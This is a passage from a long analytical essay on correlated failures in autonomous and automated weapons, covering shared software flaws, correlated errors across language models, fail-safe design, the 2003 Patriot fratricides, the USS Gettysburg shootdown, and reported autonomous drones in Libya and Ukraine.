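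US Navy drone boats had a similar problem in May 2025, according to *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, a Law in Action blog post hostile to the defence company Anduril. The Navy tried to launch 30 boats that relied on Anduril's software, but the boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled, and crews spent the night towing them to shore. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

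The boats idled and the taxis stopped, which limited the damage. Designers can program a machine to stop when it detects a fault or cannot interpret its surroundings. That would not help with the airport radar, because the program would register a clear match, which would not trigger a stop. A shared flaw that makes weapons stop could lose a battle, but one that makes them identify the wrong target with high confidence would let them keep firing.

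Finding the cause may also take a long time, according to *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a report by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. In complex systems many components depend on the same things, so when something fails, it is often unclear which component caused the failure. Operators who saw several drones attack airports would first have to work out whether the cause was the sensor, the recognition program or an enemy who had hacked the drones. Grounding every drone would be quicker, but a commander in the middle of a battle might hesitate to do that because of one report.

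### Do people make the same mistake at the same time?

Common-mode failures also occur in armies without autonomous weapons, because soldiers share training, orders and intelligence. If a hospital is missing from a no-strike list, every crew that relies on the list has the same gap in its knowledge. A headquarters that sends the wrong coordinates to ten artillery batteries may cause ten wrong attacks within minutes. Scharre contrasts identical machines with soldiers, who differ from one another, but this contrast is too sharp if it implies that human mistakes are independent.

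People, however, have a chance to notice that something is wrong. Scharre gives the example of a radio order to attack friendly forces, which soldiers would probably dismiss as an enemy trick. They might also realise that the coordinates were those of their own base. If one of the ten batteries questions the coordinates, the others may hear of it in time to hold their fire.

Scharre's most dramatic case is from 26 September 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported that five American nuclear missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought it absurd that the United States would begin a nuclear war with only five missiles, so he reported a malfunction. He was right, as satellites had registered sunlight reflecting off clouds as launches. This is good evidence that a person can reject a machine's output by thinking about the wider situation. But if people differ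 as much as Scharre believes, another officer on that shift might have reported an attack, and nobody knows what Petrov's superiors would have done with that report.

Some recent evidence suggests that AI systems' errors are more alike than people's. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the errors of the AI models GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall exactly together. The paper cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people forecasting as part of a crowd. Removing questions whose answers the models might already have seen barely changed the correlation between models.

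The gap is large, but the comparison is imperfect. When an event surprises everyone, all the forecasters are wrong in the same direction, which raises the correlation even if they reasoned separately. The human range also comes from earlier research on different questions. Independent forecasters are probably more varied than soldiers, who train together and act on the same orders.

Differences between operators also give less protection when they all rely on the same program. If 200 drones that need approval share the airport flaw, their operators all receive the same wrong suggestion. Operators who examine the pictures will catch many of the mistakes, but any who approve whatever appears on the screen will repeat the program's error almost as often as autonomous drones would.

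The number of operators then matters a great deal. If each of the 200 drones proposes a target every two minutes, 100 proposals arrive every minute, and ten operators would have six seconds for each one. Nobody can check a radar's surroundings in six seconds, though a military could still call this human control.

In December 2025, many of Waymo's driverless taxis needed help at the same time after a substation fire cut power to much of San Francisco and put out the traffic lights. Jacobs, in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*, puts the company's Bay Area fleet at more than 800 vehicles. Their software should have treated a dark signal as a junction where everyone stops and takes turns, but many cars froze, as they do when a situation is unclear. Normally, a remote worker then tells them how to proceed.

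That day the remote workers could not keep up. According to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation, the taxis made nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or longer. One held up an ambulance for 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times, and about 60 cars had to wait for someone to move them by hand. The mayor eventually asked Waymo to suspend the service, and it did.

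Unlike a taxi, which blocks the road while it waits for permission, a weapon does not fire while it waits, so an overloaded approval system is safe for bystanders as long as every target needs approval. That rule may not last long if the side using the drones is losing, because its commander would be under pressure to let operators approve targets in batches or to suspend the rule until the backlog clears.

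### Varying the software

A military could reduce the risk of a shared flaw by giving its weapons different programs. Suppose it divides the 1,000 weapons into five groups of 200, each with a program from a different company, and each program independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on any day. The average is still one failed weapon per day. The daily chance of any failure rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 200, but a failure would usually affect only 200 weapons. Two programs would fail on the same day only about once in 100,000 days, and all five would almost never fail together.

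Buying from several companies works only if their programs fail separately. Recent measurements of language models, the AI systems that generate text, suggest that models from different companies often fail together. This is only indirect evidence about weapons, because the models were answering exam questions, not looking for radars.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers, they would have matched 33 per cent of the time. In another set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, the models matched 42 per cent of the time when both were wrong, against about 13 per cent by chance.

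Models from the same company, or with the same basic design, had more errors in common. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. This is a problem for a military, which would want the most accurate programs available. Kim and colleagues also found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions both got wrong, so a defence ministry that bought both as a safeguard would have gained almost nothing. The researchers knew of no public connection between the two models.

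But random choice is a low standard, because exam writers include wrong answers that look right, and people fall for those too. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) allows for this by measuring each pair's shared errors against how often other models chose the same wrong answer to the same question. It reports that differences in how models were produced predict how often they fail alike. A military would therefore have to ask how each company built its program, and from what data, before counting it as different.

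Another option is to install several programs in every weapon and let them vote, but this helps less if the programs make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. Adding weaker models that made the same mistakes lowered the accuracy.

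Instead of following the majority, a weapon could hold fire unless all its models agreed. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, so a rule requiring all 15 to agree would have given a wrong answer at most 1.6 per cent of the time, compared with 15.7 per cent for the majority vote. The weapon would also fail to attack many real enemy radars, which a commander might accept near a city but probably not while enemy missiles were arriving.

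Extra programs bring their own risks. UNIDIR warns that backups make a system more complicated and can cause accidents by interacting in unforeseen ways. They can also make operators complacent. An operator who knows that several programs have identified the same target may look at the picture less carefully than if only one had.

### Limits on time, area and ammunition

HARM is fairly safe even with a faulty recognition program, because it has little time and space in which to make a mistake. Designers could limit the other weapons in the same way. A Harpy that dived into the sea after twenty minutes would pass fewer airports than one that searched for two and a half hours. A drone could unlock its missiles only inside a zone that the commander had checked for civilian radars. These limits can work even if nobody knows what the flaw is, but they depend on the clock and the navigation system.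 If an enemy caused a drone to miscalculate its position, it might unlock its missiles over the wrong town.

Carrying less ammunition limits the number of wrong attacks a malfunction can cause. With two missiles each instead of six, the 200 drones could make at most 400 wrong attacks rather than 1,200, however long it took to stop them. But the military would have to fly three times as many missions to attack the same number of real targets, and every flight exposes a drone to enemy fire. A commander with few drones would face these drawbacks every day to guard against an accident that might never happen.

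Stock exchanges use another kind of limit. After automated trading programs helped drive the main American share index down by nearly 10 per cent within minutes on 6 May 2010, regulators introduced "circuit breakers" that stop trading when prices fall too fast. Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* proposes using people as the military equivalent, able to halt an autonomous weapon when it begins to fail. Scharre cautions that nobody in a war can stop both sides the way a regulator can stop all the traders on an exchange. But each side can restrain its own machines. A drone could, for example, lock its missiles after every second attack until an operator had reviewed the results.

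Stopping or recalling a weapon in flight usually requires a radio link, and an enemy will try to jam it. Defense One adds that an off switch in software is useless if the software no longer responds to commands. Commanders may also choose to give up the link. UNIDIR describes one who prefers radio silence because a surprise attack depends on it, even though nobody can then monitor the weapon or shut it down. Scharre thinks cutting the link to keep hackers out would be a strange choice, because hackers can also get in during maintenance, and without a link the operators could not take back control.

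Militaries therefore have to decide in advance what a drone does when it loses contact. Under one of Scharre's options, the drone may attack only targets that a person has already approved, though it may also use limited force to defend itself. Under a riskier option, which he calls "fail-deadly", it may attack new targets without approval. An enemy could then remove the need for approval by jamming the drone's radio. Scharre would rather keep an operator in a nearby aircraft or vehicle, so that the drone can request approval over a short-range link that resists jamming.

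An armed machine that ignores commands does harm even if it never fires. Scharre compares it to a mad guard dog and credits John Borrie, a UNIDIR researcher, with the point that it would act much like a minefield. Nobody would want to enter the area, and a long-range drone could close off far more territory than mines do.

A small warhead limits how much each wrong attack destroys. Scharre contrasts a bomber carrying 40,000 pounds of bombs with a small drone armed with a pistol, which would be much less dangerous even if it chose its own targets. But warhead size does not limit the political consequences. A missile just big enough to wreck a radar could bring a neutral country into a war by hitting its radar, or convince a nuclear-armed enemy that a larger attack was about to follow.

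## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three men. Kevin Main and David Williams were the crew of a British Tornado, and Nathan White was the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. Soldiers call an attack on their own or allied forces fratricide. The Patriot is a real weapon with an automatic mode, unlike the hypothetical radar-hunting drones, and official inquiries examined both shootdowns. A Patriot crew looked at the screen and approved the launch of the missile that hit the Tornado. The F/A-18 was shot down after an officer gave an order that he meant only as preparation.

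### How a Patriot battery decides to fire

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station with a crew. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) explains that the battery's computers calculate the height, speed and path of everything the radar detects, and use these to tell aircraft from missiles and friends from enemies. The crew sees the result as a symbol on a screen. The battery can also send a coded radio signal to an aircraft, and a friendly aircraft's transponder should reply automatically. Militaries call this exchange "identification friend or foe", or IFF.

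John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, has worked with the Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he explains that the Patriot has two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the attack. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which makes it a supervised autonomous weapon. In both modes, the operator can abort a missile in flight.

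The automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system meant to destroy nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works much lower, among aircraft from both sides, where it is far easier to misidentify a target. When the Army introduced the Patriot in 1984, it therefore told crews not to use automatic mode. This changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for people to control each step of the defence. Hawley thinks the apparent success against the Scuds made the Army complacent about automatic mode.

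That success was probably much smaller than the Army believed. President George H. W. Bush announced that Patriots had shot down 41 of 42 Scuds. A congressional panel concluded in 1992 that they had shot down at most four of 47, according to MIT Technology Review.

In 2003 the batteries' main task was again to stop ballistic missiles. Defense Science Board (2005), a report by a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, notes that the batteries had no assigned role against aircraft. But they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles like the HARM, which home in on radars.

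### The Tornado

The fullest public account of the first shootdown is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry. The missile hit the Tornado at 2:48 a.m. Kuwait time on 23 March, when it was still 22 March in Britain. Scharre gives the date as 24 March, but this report uses the British inquiry's date because its investigators had the aircraft's data recorder.

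The Tornado was returning from a mission over Iraq to its base in Kuwait. As it began to descend, at about 18,000 feet, its flight path matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many types of these missiles worldwide, not just those Iraq might have had. The symbol on the Patriot crew's screen showed a missile coming straight at them. They sent an IFF signal and got no reply. With about a minute to decide, they fired, as their rules of engagement allowed.

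The battery could send encrypted IFF signals, but the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely in its power supply. Some such failures triggered no cockpit warning, so the crew had no reason to follow the procedure for returning without IFF. Ground staff checked the transponder before the engines started, but investigators found no firm evidence that it answered any signal during the mission.

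Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, which the battery had not loaded. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and it could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The investigators thought these limited communications might explain why the codes were missing. They also kept the crew from seeing the wider picture of the airspace, which might have shown that a friendly aircraft was returning.

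The investigators concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But the Army trained Patriot crews to fire early and trust the system. The crew's training had also focused on recognising general types of threat rather than on false alarms or the weapons Iraq had.

A single faulty transponder contributed to all three of the failures that Scharre counts as independent: the computer misidentified the aircraft, IFF did not work, and the operator accepted the computer's answer. The Patriot's computer treated the lack of an IFF reply as one sign of a hostile missile, and the Ministry of Defence says that an encrypted reply would have prevented the misidentification. The crew then relied on the computer's symbol and on the same lack of a reply.

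CENTCOM concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and found no negligence, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Nobody faced charges or discipline.

### The F/A-18

After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted each target checked again before a battery fired. According to Hawley, they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. The computer could still select a target, but no missile would launch until someone switched a launcher back to ready.

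On 2 April Nathan White was on a bombing run near Karbala, about 50 miles south of Baghdad, according to CBS News' *Patriot Eyed In Downing Of Navy Jet*. In Hawley's account, the Patriot system reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director, who oversaw several batteries from the battalion's command post, ordered them to bring their launchers to ready so that they would be prepared. He either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired.

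Why the missiles homed in on White's aircraft is less clear. MIT Technology Review reports that two missiles designed to hit their target directly killed him. Scharre suggests that White's aircraft may just have been nearby when a missile switched on its own seeker. Theodore Postol, an MIT physicist and long-standing critic of the Patriot, suspected that batteries close together had picked up one another's radar signals. Their computers could then have produced false targets and matched them to real aircraft. He also thought something was wrong with the missiles' homing, because they had changed course considerably to reach friendly aircraft.

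CENTCOM's investigators instead concluded that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the F/A-18 itself for an Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Both accounts could be partly right if interference made a real aircraft look like a missile, much as Postol proposed.

The difference affects who or what chose the target. If the missiles were fired at a false track and then hit White's aircraft by chance, neither a person nor the battery's computer had selected it. If the track was his aircraft, the operators had misidentified it, but according to Hawley, the officer whose order released the missiles had not yet decided to attack. The F/A-18 shootdown is therefore closer to a machine-decided kill than the Tornado shootdown was, though it is not a clear example of one.

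An Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the attack after the launch. Hawley thinks this was unfair and that the board was judging with hindsight. The precaution that commanders had added after the Tornado was shot down also made the mistake easier to make, because with the launchers on standby and the batteries in automatic mode, an order to go to "ready" was in effect an order to fire.

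### Trained to trust the computer

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory to find out how the Army had got into this situation. He worried that operators had an "absolute trust in automation". Hawley's team read the inquiry documents, interviewed people who knew the system and watched crews train.

In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) attributes the shootdowns partly to automation bias, which had made operators too trusting and less watchful. The Army inquiry found that the Patriot's organisational culture encouraged "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question".

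The causes went back years. Tests had shown that the Patriot's computer sometimes misclassified what it was tracking, but the crews' training and procedures did not reflect this. Crews practised fixed drills and passed evaluations by performing them well. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied". The Army inquiry concluded that the Patriot was too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

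Automation bias only partly explains the Tornado shootdown. The crew did some checking before they accepted the symbol, by sending an IFF signal. They believed a missile was about to hit them, and they had a minute and little outside information to prove otherwise. A more sceptical crew might have waited long enough for the computer to correct itself, or might have fired too. Hawley himself warns against putting too much blame on operators who did what the Army had taught them.

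The tactical director's mistake was mainly to misunderstand what the machine would do next, rather than to trust a wrong recommendation. Teaching him to doubt the computer's identifications might have helped, but he also needed to know, under pressure, which mode his batteries were in.

Crews found it hard to stay alert because they almost never had to make such a decision. Vane described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

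### Two in eleven, or two in millions

American Patriot units made 11 attacks during the invasion, nine on Iraqi missiles and two on friendly aircraft. By this count, 18 per cent of their attacks were fratricides, a rate the Army considered unacceptable.

The Defense Science Board counts opportunities for a mistake instead. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, and some 60 Patriot batteries were in the region, so a battery could have observed a friendly aircraft millions of times. If every flight had come within range of every battery once, there would have been

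41,000 × 60 = 2,460,000 encounters

Two shootdowns would then mean fewer than one per million encounters. This figure is rough, because most aircraft never came near most batteries and some passed the same one repeatedly. The number of batteries is also uncertain. The Defense Science Board elsewhere gives up to 40 American and 22 allied batteries, while the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) gives 41 and 13. The Army's total would still give more than two million encounters.

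At the earlier example's error rate of 1 in 10,000, the Patriots would have attacked 246 friendly aircraft in 2.46 million encounters. Their actual error rate was about a hundredth of that, and they still killed three people. For a 90 per cent chance of no fratricides in that many independent encounters, a weapon would need an error rate below about 1 in 23 million. No army could fly enough aircraft past a battery in peacetime to show that the weapon met this standard.

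Both counts are correct, but they measure different things. Two aircraft were lost in 41,000 flights, so the risk to a pilot was about one in 20,000 per flight. An operator who sees a missile symbol can't use that figure to judge how likely the symbol is to be a real missile.

The operator's problem comes from the number of friendly flights, which the Defense Science Board puts at 4,000 for each enemy missile that the Patriots engaged. Even if the computer had mistaken only one friendly flight in a thousand for a missile, it would have raised 41 false alarms during the invasion and nine real ones. An operator who trusted every alarm would have been wrong about four times in five.

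The Defense Science Board observes that a largely automatic system with operators who trust it would suit a heavy missile attack. If hundreds of missiles were arriving and few friendly aircraft were in the air, nearly every alarm would be real, and hesitating would be more dangerous than firing too readily. The same system and training could be reckless in a war with few missiles and many friendly aircraft.

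### Were the accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* that some technologies will always have serious accidents, however careful their operators are. He was describing systems whose parts interact in so many ways that nobody can foresee every combination of failures, and have so little slack between them that one failure causes the next before anyone can intervene. Such accidents may be rare, but he called them "normal" because they will happen given enough time.

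Scharre illustrates the theory with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. Moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, so no water got through. A repair tag covered the light that would have shown this. As pressure rose, a relief valve opened to let out steam and then stuck open, and its indicator light failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators took eight minutes to discover the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to discover the open one. Nobody died, but the cleanup cost a billion dollars.

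The F/A-18 shootdown fits Perrow's theory well. Radar interference, launchers on standby, automatic mode and an order to get ready were each fairly harmless alone, but together they caused missiles to launch within moments. The standby rule was supposed to add slack, but one order was enough to remove it.

The Tornado shootdown is harder to excuse as an unforeseeable combination of failures, because the Army already knew about several of the weaknesses involved. Encrypted IFF had performed badly in many exercises, and the Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that nobody had been determined enough to fix it. Tests had also revealed the computer's classification errors.

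Other researchers, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts at Berkeley, were more optimistic than Perrow. From the 1980s they studied what they called high-reliability organisations, such as air traffic control and aircraft carriers, which do dangerous work with few accidents. In these organisations people report small faults before they grow, practise constantly, and let junior staff stop an operation that looks unsafe. On this view, accidents depend less on the technology than on how people run it.

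A well-known example is SUBSAFE, the safety programme the US Navy set up after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people on board. It covers the parts that keep water out and those that let a flooding submarine return to the surface. Builders and repairers must document that their work on these parts meets the required standard, and auditors check the evidence. The only submarine the Navy has lost since then, the Scorpion in 1968, was not SUBSAFE-certified.

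This record does not refute Perrow, who could reply that the accident has not happened yet. But if careful management can postpone an accident for longer than a weapon stays in service, it matters little to the weapon's users whether the accident is inevitable.

A more serious doubt is whether an air defence unit could copy the submariners. SUBSAFE concentrates on flooding, a limited danger that does not adapt, whereas an air defence crew faces an enemy trying to make its weapon fail. Submariners also operate their equipment every day at sea, but a Patriot crew may wait years for a real attack and then meet conditions that nobody rehearsed. Even so, the Army could have repaired IFF and trained crews on false alarms without solving any of these problems.

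### What the operators could still do

Scharre distinguishes three roles a person can have in using a weapon. An essential operator does something the weapon needs in order to work. A moral agent judges whether the attack is right, for example whether destroying the target is worth the danger to civilians. A fail-safe stops the weapon if it malfunctions or the situation changes.

One person can operate a weapon, judge the attack and stop it. In April 1999, during the air campaign over Kosovo, an American F-15E crew launched a missile at a suspected radar in Serbia. A crew member steered the missile using an infrared sensor in its nose. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture became clearer and showed what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, he decided to steer the missile into an empty field, using the same controls he had used to guide it toward the target.

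The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado fulfilled their role as essential operators, since the battery needed their approval and the missile hit its target. Their moral judgement was also reasonable given the information they had, because soldiers may shoot down a missile that is attacking them. That information was wrong, and nobody discovered the error in time to act as a fail-safe. In the case of the F/A-18, nobody made the moral judgement. The tactical director had ordered preparations, and the battery fired before he had decided whether an attack was right. The fail-safe also failed, since nobody aborted the missiles.

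Scharre argues that people nevertheless kept the accidents from becoming a massacre. Once they realised that something was wrong, they regained control of the Patriots and stopped them. He thinks the rare combination of circumstances that led to the loss of the F/A-18 would probably not have recurred, but the one that led to the loss of the Tornado could have. Patriot crews had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in exercises. Soon after the Tornado was lost, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and destroyed its radar. Nobody was hurt. If no one had been able to stop it, an automatic Patriot might have kept attacking aircraft as they returned from Iraq, so the human fail-safe reduced the damage it could do.

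This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. A third aircraft would have been in danger only if the computer had mistaken it for a missile and it had failed to identify itself. If that happened only a couple of times during the invasion, the toll would have stayed low even without a quick reaction. The people who intervened after the Tornado shootdown also created the standby arrangement that contributed to White's death less than two weeks later. They limited the harm from the fault they knew about, but they could not foresee how their precaution would interact with the automatic mode.

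Both countries later made changes aimed at the same weaknesses. The Army gave battalion command posts satellite radios and improved the software that classifies objects in the air. The Royal Air Force's strike commander recommended that every aircraft confirm its IFF with a control authority after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning respond to every kind of IFF failure. The Defense Science Board wanted new software, displays and training to give Patriot operators more control over the weapon.

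### The USS Gettysburg

Crewed air defences have continued to attack friendly aircraft. On 22 December 2024 the American cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a Navy F/A-18F over the Red Sea. Both aviators ejected safely, according to a CENTCOM statement reported in Fabey's *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* describes the 152-page investigation into the USS Gettysburg's shootdown of a Navy F/A-18F. Within about a minute, the ship fired one missile that hit the jet and another that missed a second F/A-18F. The crew also targeted a third but did not fire. The investigators called the incident entirely avoidable and blamed an established pattern of miscommunication and oversights. The captain poorly understood what was happening around the ship, and his team could not help him regain that understanding. According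 to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, had attacked with drones and anti-ship missiles earlier than the crew expected, which put more strain on people and equipment.

These findings describe mistakes by people, not a ship that fired on its own. Automation may still have contributed, since a crew in a windowless room below deck knows an aircraft only from what its computers display. American F-15s were also reported lost over Kuwait in March 2026, but a loss alone does not show whether automation was involved.

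The Gettysburg's crew fired at two friendly aircraft in about a minute, as many as the Patriots shot down during the entire invasion of Iraq. A person had the authority to refuse each launch, but that gave little protection while the captain misunderstood what was in the air.

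## Drones that choose their own targets in Libya and Ukraine

A Patriot crew can abort a missile in flight, but since 2020, reports from the wars in Libya and Ukraine have described small drones that attack when nobody is in contact with them. Most AI-equipped drones in Ukraine still strike only what a person has marked, but a few models appear to search for targets and choose among them. Ukrainian investigators believe that one of these killed three civilians in July 2026. The evidence is weaker than many headlines suggested, and no published account describes a malfunction that killed large numbers of people.

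### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In March 2020, during Libya's civil war, forces of the UN-backed government broke out of Tripoli with Turkish help and drove back the troops of Khalifa Haftar, a rival commander. A year later, the UN Panel of Experts on Libya wrote that drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down Haftar's retreating soldiers and supply convoys. The Kargu-2 is a small, four-rotor Turkish drone that dives into its target. The panel added that these weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" to an operator. *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Rešlová's teaching case for the ICRC, reprints the passage.

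The panel wrote that remotely piloted aircraft "or" autonomous weapons had attacked, which leaves open which of them did. A drone that can attack without a link to its operator may still have had one at the time. Many news outlets went further than the panel and reported that a robot might have killed people on its own for the first time. The panel also mentions "significant casualties". The phrase comes straight after a reference to Haftar's Pantsir air defence systems and seems to describe losses among those, though James Vincent of The Verge, whose article Rešlová also reprints, took it to mean Haftar's soldiers.

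The experts Vincent quoted disagreed. Zachary Kallenborn, a drone researcher, said the panel "heavily implies" that the weapons had used machine learning to find targets. Jack McDonald of King's College London accepted that someone could use a Kargu-2 that way, but said "we don't necessarily know if it was". Forces in the same battle also fired howitzers and long-range missiles, so it is hard to attribute any particular death to a drone.

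The manufacturer's statements do not settle the matter either, because STM had a commercial reason to advertise autonomy and a political reason to deny it later. The Independent's *Military drones may have attacked humans for first time* reports that STM had advertised a drone that used machine learning to select and attack targets. After the UN report made the news, the company denied that its drone could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* (2021).

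Remnants of a Kargu-2 were found in Libya, according to Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya*. The remnants show that the drone was there, but not how it chose its targets. Kallenborn points out that a Kargu-2 operating autonomously looks exactly like one flown remotely by a person, because the difference is in the programming.

### Drones that finish an attack on a marked target

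There is much more evidence from Ukraine, but most of it concerns semi-autonomous drones. The operator flies the drone to the area, finds a target on the video and marks it. Software then tracks the target and steers the drone towards it, even if the radio link fails. Ukrainian soldiers call this "target lock".

VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu*, a Vietnamese report from January 2026, describes a Ukrainian attack on abandoned warehouses near the village of Borysivka, where scouts had seen signs of a Russian drone team. Two pilots attacked with ordinary drones, but Russian jamming cut their links and the drones crashed. A third pilot then flew a Bumblebee, a small drone with targeting software. His navigator confirmed the building by checking the video against a digital map, and the pilot locked on and handed control to the software. The drone lost contact near the ground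 but kept going and exploded against the outer wall. According to the manufacturer, Bumblebees had flown more than 1,000 combat missions by spring 2025.

Russia has similar weapons. Bondar (2026) examines several of them in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. The Lancet is a loitering munition that costs around $50,000. Its operator picks the target and can switch on software that guides the final approach. The Molniya is an aircraft made of foam and plywood that initially cost about $300. Its standard software follows a moving patch of the picture that stands out from the background. The software does not identify the object, so it will follow a bus if the operator locks on to one. Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s and about 400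 Lancets in September 2025.

### What a drone does when it loses its link

Jamming is the main reason for this software. A pilot needs to receive video from the drone and send commands back, and can't steer it if a jammer blocks either signal. Armies also jam satellite navigation, so a drone may be unable to calculate its position. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses combat experience for a Ukrainian regiment, told Business Insider in August 2026 that some drones lose contact even without jamming, because a steep dive turns the antenna away from the satellite.

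A fibre-optic cable between the pilot and the drone solves the radio problem, but Bondar notes that its weight leaves less room for explosives and shortens the flight. Guidance software adds no weight, and one Ukrainian guidance module costs $50 to $100, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*, which summarises another CSIS report. With such guidance, one or two drones can often do what used to take eight or nine.

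A designer still has to choose what a drone does when it loses contact. It can stop attacking (fail-safe), only defend itself (fail-dangerous), or attack new targets without approval, which Scharre calls "fail-deadly".

These options suit a large drone that carries missiles and flies home. A single-use drone cannot defend itself, because its only weapon is its own warhead. If it aborts an attack, it has to come down somewhere with the warhead on board and, like a dud shell, may endanger whoever finds it. That would usually still do less harm than a strike on the wrong target.

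Target lock is a compromise, since the drone continues its attack but makes no new choice. Its weakness is that the scene can change after the pilot loses contact. According to The Decoder, the distance at which Ukrainian software recognises targets has grown from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat and two in ideal conditions. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers those distances in 11, 36 and 72 seconds respectively. The F-15E crew member over Serbia needed nine seconds to recognise a church and decide to steer his missile away. A pilot who locked on from a kilometre away and then lost the link could not steer the drone away, even if a second drone clearly showed that the target was wrong.

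In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones in lorries to places near Russian air bases and reported hitting 41 aircraft. Ukraine said that when some drones lost their signal, they used artificial intelligence to continue along a planned route, and their warheads activated automatically when the drones detected targets. If the software chose which aircraft to hit, these drones were autonomous for the last part of the flight. But people had chosen the base and the type of target, and a bomber on a military airfield is among the easiest targets in war to tell from a civilian object.

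A drone that searches for targets and has no radio is fail-deadly from take-off, because it never has a link to an operator. *Without GPS and constant communication*, a September 2026 survey of the technology by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, cites one expert who expects that operators will still guide a drone to the right area and let it search only there. He warns that if the drone had to fly 200 kilometres alone, an error along the way could make it a threat to civilians or its own side.

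### Drones that search and choose

Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a Ukrainian drone company, told New Scientist that his drones had killed without human direction in 2024. In what he calls "Terminator mode", they had no connection to an operator and sent back no video. "Everything it sees will be killed", he said, as quoted in AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*. According to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), ten of the drones flew towards the front near Bakhmut and reportedly killed two Russian soldiers.

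Kokhanovskyy is in a position to know, but he also sells drones, and Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) still treated his claim as unconfirmed two months after the claim appeared. If he is right, these deaths are much clearer examples of machines deciding to kill than anything in Libya. The drones would have done what he intended, so the deaths would not have been a malfunction. Under the same instructions, the drones would also have killed a soldier who was wounded or trying to surrender.

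The company did not repeat the test, and Ukraine does not seem to have put such drones into regular use. The CSIS report that The Decoder summarises found no fully autonomous weapons on the Ukrainian battlefield, and Zhluktenko said in August 2026 that people remained closely involved in every system in use. But Meduza (2026), a Russian news outlet in exile, reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently the defence minister, said Ukraine is testing drones in occupied Crimea that select their own targets. Nobody has reported deaths from those tests.

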